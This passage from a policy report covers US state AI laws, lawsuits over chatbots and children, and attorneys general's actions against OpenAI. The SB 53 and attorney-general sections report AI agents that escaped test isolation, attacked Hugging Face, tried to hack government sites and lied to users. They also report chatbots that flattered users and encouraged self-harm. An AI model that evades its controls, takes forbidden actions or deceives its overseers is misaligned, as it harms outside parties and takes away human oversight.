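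Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describe Anthropic as an early supporter of SB 53 that would still prefer a consistent federal approach. OpenAI's position changed more, from opposing a California law to asking the state to strengthen it.

Large developers had reasons to accept a transparency law. According to the legislature's findings in SB 53, the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Much of the law required them to continue this practice and required their competitors to do the same. In the December 2025 discussion by Bateman and colleagues, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called SB 53 a compromise with "industry buy-in" and warned that undoing it could leave companies worse off by breaking a fragile peace between those who wanted faster development and those who wanted more safety.

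Congress had passed no AI safety law, which gave the states another reason to act. Newsom had already said that federal inaction might justify a California law, and he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the law, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

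New York adopted most of California's definitions, which weakened the coalition's warning about a patchwork of conflicting state laws. A company can use largely the same framework and model reports in both states, though it must meet New York's shorter deadline and file an extra statement there. Other states could still choose different rules.

### How much the coalition gained from weaker laws

The coalition did not stop either law, but it can reasonably claim to have influenced both. Neither law requires an independent audit, and neither prevents a developer from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous if the release does not violate the company's published framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be subject to it. A company might find it cheaper to pay than to delay an important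 model, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

There is good evidence that industry pressure produced some of these changes. The California committee said SB 53 was cut back because of opponents' concerns, and Andrews connected New York's amendments to lobbying by technology companies. But the pressure may not all have come from the deregulatory coalition. Companies that accepted regulation could also have wanted smaller penalties or clearer duties, and the record does not show which company obtained each change.

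Some changes made the laws stronger. The amended RAISE Act counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, whereas the June version required at least 100 victims. The amendments also added the new office and the fees to fund it. SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53, but it never became law. Unless legislators could persuade Newsom to accept a stricter bill in 2025, the alternative to SB 53 was another year without a frontier safety law.

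The coalition kept opposing both laws after they were weakened, and Trump's December order still threatened them through its clause on compelled disclosure. Neither law contained audits or release bans, so removing those provisions was probably not the coalition's only aim. It had won large concessions on what the laws required but had lost on whether states could regulate frontier developers at all.

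### SB 53 in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. No penalty under the act is on record, and there is still little public evidence of how well it works. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 2027.

During a security test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public.

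The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the July incident had not affected its customers' data. Bonta also accused the company of obstructing his investigation. The complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

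Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, and news reports of the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, though Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason. The definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack on Hugging Face hurt anyone. The damage would also have to be enormous to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bonta might instead have used the law's ban on misleading statements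 about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident in SB 53 to those that "actually result in harm", one of the changes they made to satisfy opponents. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the attack, because both counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it. The amended RAISE Act uses California's narrower definition, but New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements once the law takes effect.

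## State bills that failed or were weakened in Utah, Florida, Texas and Colorado

The deregulatory coalition did better in other states. Republican leaders in the Utah and Florida Houses let AI bills die in 2026 after the White House objected to them. Texas narrowed its AI bill before passing it in 2025, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. Of the four, only Utah's bill closely resembled the frontier safety laws of California and New York.

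| State | Bill | Result | Who stopped or cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286, on frontier models and child safety | Died in the House, March 2026 | House Republican leaders, under White House pressure |
| Florida | SB 482, the "AI Bill of Rights" | Passed the Senate twice in 2026; the House never voted | House Speaker Daniel Perez, who agreed with the White House and was feuding with the governor |
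| Texas | HB 1709, refiled as HB 149 | Became law in 2025, limited largely to government use of AI | Its own sponsor, after industry objections |
| Colorado | SB 24-205, the AI Act of 2024 | Legislature replaced it in May 2026 | Democratic leaders, after years of industry complaints and a lawsuit |

### Utah's frontier safety bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286 for Utah's 2026 session. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), followed SB 53 closely. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds and required much the same safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports. Its maximum penalties matched New York's.

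Fiefia's bill went further than California's SB 53 in several respects. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. It would have had to report any case in which the chatbot did something to a minor that, if a human had done it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress. The whistleblower rules covered all employees of a frontier developer, not just those with safety duties. A loss of control counted as a critical incident if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill was more likely than SB 53 to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

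A Utah House committee backed HB 286 unanimously in late January. White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward, and a source told Axios that no change would have satisfied them. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs put its opposition in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the proposal "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo contains no legal argument or suggested amendments.

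Casey Snider, the Republican House majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside on the floor. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) dates this to a few days after the memo. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the bill had been stuck since the beginning of February, around the time the White House started calling Fiefia. The session ended on 6 March without a final House vote.

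Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz was slightly more specific, saying he could understand the administration's worry about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

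The bill's text gives that worry little support. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact published documents to protect national security. It also allowed Utah's AI office to pass reports on stolen models or weapons risks to the federal government. Legislators could have made this compulsory if the White House had asked, which would have addressed the more reasonable objection that such reports belong with federal agencies.

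The evidence that the White House stopped HB 286 is strong but circumstantial. The bill had unanimous support in committee but lost momentum as officials began to object. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center in Utah, told Axios that the memo caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Schultz acknowledged the administration's concerns and said the House would keep studying the bill.

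Some Utah legislators may have had doubts of their own. Fiefia's other AI bill that year, HB 438, dealt only with companion chatbots. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, and banned sexual content and the promotion of self-harm in conversations with minors. Schultz had promised that the House would "for sure" move the bill forward, and it passed there 68 to 1. But it fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. The White House memo did not mention HB 438, so the memo alone cannot explain the bill's defeat.

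A week after the memo, Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, told an audience in Washington that "regulation should be left to the states" and that he would act against companies selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". But he said it was "one thing" for a company to develop a model in competition with China. That distinction supports HB 286's child-protection provisions much better than its catastrophic-risk provisions, which applied to developers whether or not they sold anything to children.

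Fiefia opposed the White House and still won a Republican primary in June, defeating a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result alone does not show that voters were rewarding him for his position on AI. He will enter the Senate in 2027 and could introduce a similar bill there.

### DeSantis and the Florida House

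Florida's AI Bill of Rights would have stopped minors from using companion chatbots without a parent's consent and required the chatbots to remind users that they were not human. It would also have restricted AI in elementary schools, protected people's names and likenesses, and limited state contracts with certain foreign companies. It did not regulate frontier models as such. Caputo (2026), in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*, reports that companies would have had 45 days to correct most violations before facing fines of $50,000. A company that recklessly let a minor onto its platform without consent could also have owed that minor up to $10,000.

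The Florida Senate passed the bill 35–2 on 4 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*. The House version was assigned to four committees and never reached the floor. Governor Ron DeSantis then called a special session in late April, mainly to redraw the state's congressional districts, and added AI and vaccines to the agenda. Within minutes of opening the session, Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker, announced that the House would not consider AI or vaccines because none of its members had filed a bill on either.

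The Senate passed the AI bill again the same day. Route Fifty's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reports only one vote against it, from Erin Grall, a Republican who thought the bill too weak because it did not let individuals sue companies.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, first reported that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff to oppose the bill. Its sources were anonymous, but Perez publicly agreed with the administration. He said the federal government had "first dibs" on AI and that neither Trump's order nor the federal legislation under discussion gave states a mandate to produce "50 different proposals".

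States do not need a mandate, however, and Congress had passed no law to stop them. The national law that Trump's order proposed would also have exempted child-safety rules, which made up much of DeSantis's bill. Perez therefore chose to defer to Washington when no law required it.

Perez's quarrel with DeSantis was probably just as important. For years the House had given DeSantis almost everything he wanted, but Perez set out to make it independent of the governor when he became speaker, and the two men had feuded since. Perez also refused to consider the vaccine bill, which a disagreement over AI policy could not explain. Public approval could not help DeSantis if Perez would not hold a vote, and DeSantis had less leverage because term limits required him to leave office in January 2027.

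DeSantis blamed the "Big Tech cartel" for the House's decision. The technology industry benefited, but his accusation is not evidence that companies had persuaded Perez. Cost doesn't explain much of the decision either. According to The Capitolist, the state's legal department asked for $987,062 to hire four more attorneys and two investigators, a very small sum for a state of Florida's size.

Some conservatives defended Perez on policy grounds. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, called the bill "troublingly broad and vague" in *Profile in Courage* (2026) and said stopping it would protect innovation. The criticism has some merit, because the bill combined chatbots, schools, personal likenesses and government contracts. But the House could have narrowed the bill or passed the chatbot rules alone.

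Perez's successor as speaker, Sam Garrison, seems less willing to wait for Congress. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that he had urged members to treat the dangers of AI with urgency. If the House now passes a similar bill, that would suggest Perez was a larger obstacle than the Republican majority.

### White House calls to other states

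The administration took its campaign to other Republican states in the spring. In Tennessee, a bill by Ken Yager originally resembled California's and New York's transparency rules. On 7 April he told a committee that he was amending it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. The new version covered only chatbots, and Yager stressed that it did not regulate a company merely for being a frontier developer. Axios reported that a similar bill in Nebraska, by Tanya Storer, was also narrowed to chatbots after White House officials spoke to lawmakers.

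Yager's statement is the clearest evidence of federal influence on any of these bills, because a sponsor publicly acknowledged it. It also indicates what the administration would accept. The Tennessee and Nebraska bills kept their chatbot rules but lost the wider duties on frontier developers.

In Missouri, Joe Nicola proposed making the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for harm it caused. Two fellow Republicans held up his bill because they feared the state would lose almost $90 million in federal broadband money under Trump's December order. Nicola told The Daily Signal that he then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who considered the bill too broad and its penalties "a bit steep". By April Nicola was working on the eleventh version of the bill.

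Democrats in Virginia, where they held the majority, also set aside or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly because they feared losing broadband funds, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. No state had lost such funds over AI.

The pressure also caused resentment. In March, 50 Republican state legislators told Trump they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to make lawmakers abandon AI safety bills, Axios reported. A source involved in the Tennessee bill told The Daily Signal that intervening in the home states of Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" in the US Senate, where the White House needed both senators' support for a national law.

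### How Texas narrowed its AI law

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, narrowed his own AI bill, and federal pressure does not explain why. He filed the original, HB 1709, on 23 December 2024, before Trump took office. It met "aggressive pushback" from the technology industry and free-market groups, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). On 14 March 2025 he filed a new version, HB 149, whose main provisions applied largely to AI that government agencies developed or used.

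The House passed the narrower bill 146–3 in April and accepted the Senate's amendments 121–17 on 30 May (journal of the Texas Senate, 2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June.

Industry lobbying is the most likely reason for the change. TCAI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, had an interest in blaming companies, but the timing supports its account. Capriglione's rewrite gave the industry the main concession before the White House began pressing individual states. It came two months before the US House passed its moratorium and nine months before Trump's order against state AI laws.

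Legislators who wanted to regulate AI could still cite Texas as an example. Nicola told his worried colleagues in Missouri that Texas had passed an AI law and the White House had not withheld any money.

### Colorado's replacement of its AI Act

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's original act on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and instead postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026.

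On 14 May 2026 Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments.

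The new law relies mainly on notices and individual rights. A company must tell people when it uses such a system to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision. Developers must tell their business customers about a system's intended uses, known limits and types of training data.

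Discrimination remains illegal, and the new law divides responsibility between developers and the companies using their systems according to their share of the fault. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a company cannot use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discrimination. These provisions help people after a system has harmed them, whereas the original act also required companies to look for discrimination beforehand.

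Companies had campaigned against the original act long before the federal government sued. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations in which many in the technology industry warned that the act would drive companies away from the state. Goodwin also links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes, and the Democratic leaders of both chambers sponsored them.

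The lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department probably made replacing the old act more urgent. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act while the case continued, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The court had not decided whether the act was constitutional. The legislature passed the replacement about two weeks later. But Polis's reservations and the failed amendments of 2025 show that Colorado was looking for a way to weaken the act well before the lawsuit.

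In October Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, kept the January 2027 date in his draft rules but promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise would not bind the state. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties.

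Weiser's draft rules also covered a second Colorado AI law from 2026, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act, which deals with chatbot safety. As in Tennessee and Nebraska, rules on chatbots fared better than broader duties on AI companies.

### The small number of frontier bills

The Florida, Texas and Colorado measures were among the most prominent state proposals on AI, but none of them was a frontier safety bill. The coalition's figure of 1,000 state AI bills can therefore make the effort to regulate frontier models look larger than it was.

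By September 2026 at least three states had enacted frontier safety laws. Illinois had joined California and New York, and its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a yearly independent audit, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* (葉, 2026). Legislators in California and New York had removed that requirement from their own bills. All three states had Democratic governors. Republicans introduced the comparable bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, Republican-led states where the White House had more influence. All three bills either died or lost their rules for frontier developers.

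## Child-safety advocates and state attorneys general

White House officials pressed lawmakers in Tennessee and Nebraska to drop duties on frontier developers but left the rules on chatbots alone. The coalition found arguments about harm to children the hardest to resist. Its members could dismiss a warning about biological weapons as speculation, but parents were describing deaths that had already happened. State attorneys general later sued OpenAI under consumer laws that long predated ChatGPT, and by the autumn of 2026 some were asking courts to restrict the development of new models.

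### The parents' lawsuits

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. That October Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the chatbot drew her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, did not direct him to help when he mentioned suicide, and urged him to "come home" shortly before he died. Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new protections for minors. Google said it had played no part in designing or running the product.

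Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, much as it protects a book or a video game. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to accept this so early in the case, and she let most of the claims proceed. Garcia could therefore argue that the app was a defective product, which did not require a law about AI. That autumn Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

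The settlement left the free-speech question open. That question has since come up in a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, had killed himself that April. The Raines alleged that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model before a rival Google product.

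OpenAI expressed sympathy, acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and introduced parental controls. In court it denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The Raines' case was also relevant to frontier safety because the family alleged that the company's rushed testing of its model had contributed to the death.

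### Meta's chatbot rules and the Senate hearing

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them. That explanation was hard to reconcile with Reuters' finding that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day.

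On 16 September Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother from Texas testified. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had turned from a homework helper into a "suicide coach". The same day, OpenAI announced that it would try to estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT. A few days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, whose leaders Trump had appointed, had ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots.

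The Raines' lawsuit, the Meta leak and the hearing all came after the Senate's 99–1 vote, so they cannot explain it. They probably affected the coalition's next attempts. By November the non-profit arm of Leading the Future was promising in its advertisements that a national AI law would protect children, and Trump's December order exempted child safety from the law he wanted Congress to pass.

### California's SB 243

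On 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots by the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not customer-service bots or most characters in video games.

A company that runs a companion chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referring users to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred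 users to crisis services.

SB 243, the chatbot law, lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53 gives the public no such right and leaves penalties to the attorney general. Parents can therefore enforce SB 243 even if the state has other priorities.

The industry could still limit what legislators did for children. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology trade groups opposed it, and Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using the products. This was a reasonable concern, since no developer can rule out every harmful answer. But as with SB 53 and SB 1047, he signed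 the bill that relied on disclosure and procedures and vetoed the one that would have kept a risky product off the market.

Other states followed, and in June PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described them as filling a gap Congress had left. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies were trying to shape these bills to exempt some of their main products. McQue also interviewed Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Few companies wanted to oppose a parent like Montoya openly, and a narrow definition in a bill attracted much less attention than open opposition would.

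### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. As introduced, the bill would:

- ban companies from offering AI companions to minors;
- require chatbot providers to check every user's age by a more reliable method than asking for a date of birth;
- make chatbots state that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes;
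- create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for offering a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide or violence.

The GUARD Act is much stricter than SB 243, which lets minors use companion chatbots and does not require age checks. It had not become law by late November 2026, and there is no record of a full Senate vote on it.

Part of the difficulty was competition from other bills. In June 2026 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader set of rules on children's safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A month later Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a milder bill than Hawley's. It would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from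 encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The House and Senate also disagreed about how to protect children. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals to protect them from addictive design and AI chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators considered "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Members of both parties said they wanted to protect children, but the disagreement delayed a law.

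### Objections to age checks

A company can't keep minors out without checking adults too. Under the GUARD Act, an adult who wanted help with a tax form might have to show an identity document or submit to a face scan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill largely for this reason. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and a record linking those conversations to a verified identity would be valuable to thieves and could be subpoenaed. Some adults have no suitable document, and others would stop asking sensitive questions.

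The constitutional objection is that people have a right to read and speak anonymously, and that minors have free-speech rights of their own. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, because a state may keep sexually explicit material from children even if this burdens adults. Minors are entitled to see most of what a general-purpose chatbot produces, so an age-check requirement limited to sexual role-play would be easier to defend in court than one covering every chatbot.

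Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, doubts that the checks would work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media laws that did not work. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce another patchwork of state laws.

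Supporters of age checks can reply that the existing system barely works. Florida alleges that a child can open a ChatGPT account with a false date of birth, or use the service without an account. SB 243 avoids the privacy problem by applying its rules for minors only when the company knows a user's age, but this may give companies a reason not to find out how old their users are.

### Letters to AI companies

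On 25 August 2025, eleven days after the Reuters report on Meta, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to about a dozen AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They demanded that the companies protect children from sexualised conversations and warned that any company that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it". The group was larger than the 40 who had written to Congress about the moratorium that May.

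In September Rob Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, told OpenAI that recent deaths linked to chatbots were unacceptable. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI, based in California and incorporated in Delaware, needed both of them to accept its plan to reorganise its for-profit business. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by the company's response to the Raines' lawsuit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, after agreeing that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could stop the release of a model.

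Forty-two attorneys general sent a second joint letter in December, the same week as Trump's order against state AI laws. Bonifield reports in *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI* that they described AI as "a danger to the public" and said chatbots might be breaking state laws. They were worried about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, in which a chatbot flatters users or encourages false beliefs. They asked 13 companies to test for such answers before releasing a model and to let independent auditors examine their systems. Such audits went beyond what SB 53 required, but companies could refuse the request.

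In early August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general sent Altman the next major letter, which was not about children. All were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The state attorneys general (2026) accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and said its inability to control its products might put their citizens at imminent risk.

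The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, including material on the unreleased model involved, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, said that in the letter they also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them safely. Iowa's list of signatories includes Arkansas, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office lists Alaska instead in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

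Attorneys general can follow a letter with a subpoena, which a company cannot simply ignore. In June, as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, a group of them subpoenaed it for documents on how it protected ChatGPT's users (Mealha, 2026, *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, sent another subpoena on 21 August to find out whether the Hugging Face break-in had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

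### Florida's suit against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general and a former chief of staff to Ron DeSantis, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. About a month earlier, the Florida House had refused to consider DeSantis's AI bill. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids".

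In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, assist mass shooters and make teenagers dependent on it. The state also alleges that OpenAI collected personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It brought claims for deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable.

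Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of those children as separate violations, the penalty could reach $200 million. SB 53, a new law on frontier models, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The older consumer law could therefore cost a company more, but Florida would first have to persuade a court to count violations this way.

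Uthmeier's office wrote the complaint to keep the case in state court. The complaint cited the federal law on children's online privacy only as evidence of what counts as unfair, and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The case still moved to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked to have it returned (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

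Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. He wanted to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. This was much more than DeSantis had asked the legislature for. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state also objected to the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

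His evidence had also changed, and the motion now relied heavily on the actions of OpenAI's agents, citing the attack on Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved badly. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), most of the incidents examined so far had caused no known harm.

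OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models, saying it would resume once it had better safeguards. Florida's lawyers argued that the company had in effect endorsed the injunction and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". A court order would stop OpenAI from ending the pause whenever it chose. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development started with what companies did themselves, and that the company wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

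No ruling on the motion is on record. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT concerns people in Florida, but OpenAI builds its models elsewhere, and a Florida judge would decide how it could build them for customers everywhere. The coalition had long complained about one state regulating the whole country, usually with California in mind, but now a Republican attorney general was attempting it without a new law.

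### The suits by eight states and California

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona had Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The article also notes that 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. The states alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They said the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

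The states also accused OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies and lied to their users. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), lists suicides and cyberattacks alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states asked the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show they were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). None of the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois imposes such a restriction.

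OpenAI responded mainly on child safety, citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then. If they did, the states would have a weaker case for a court order to change the product, but they could still seek penalties for past conduct. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

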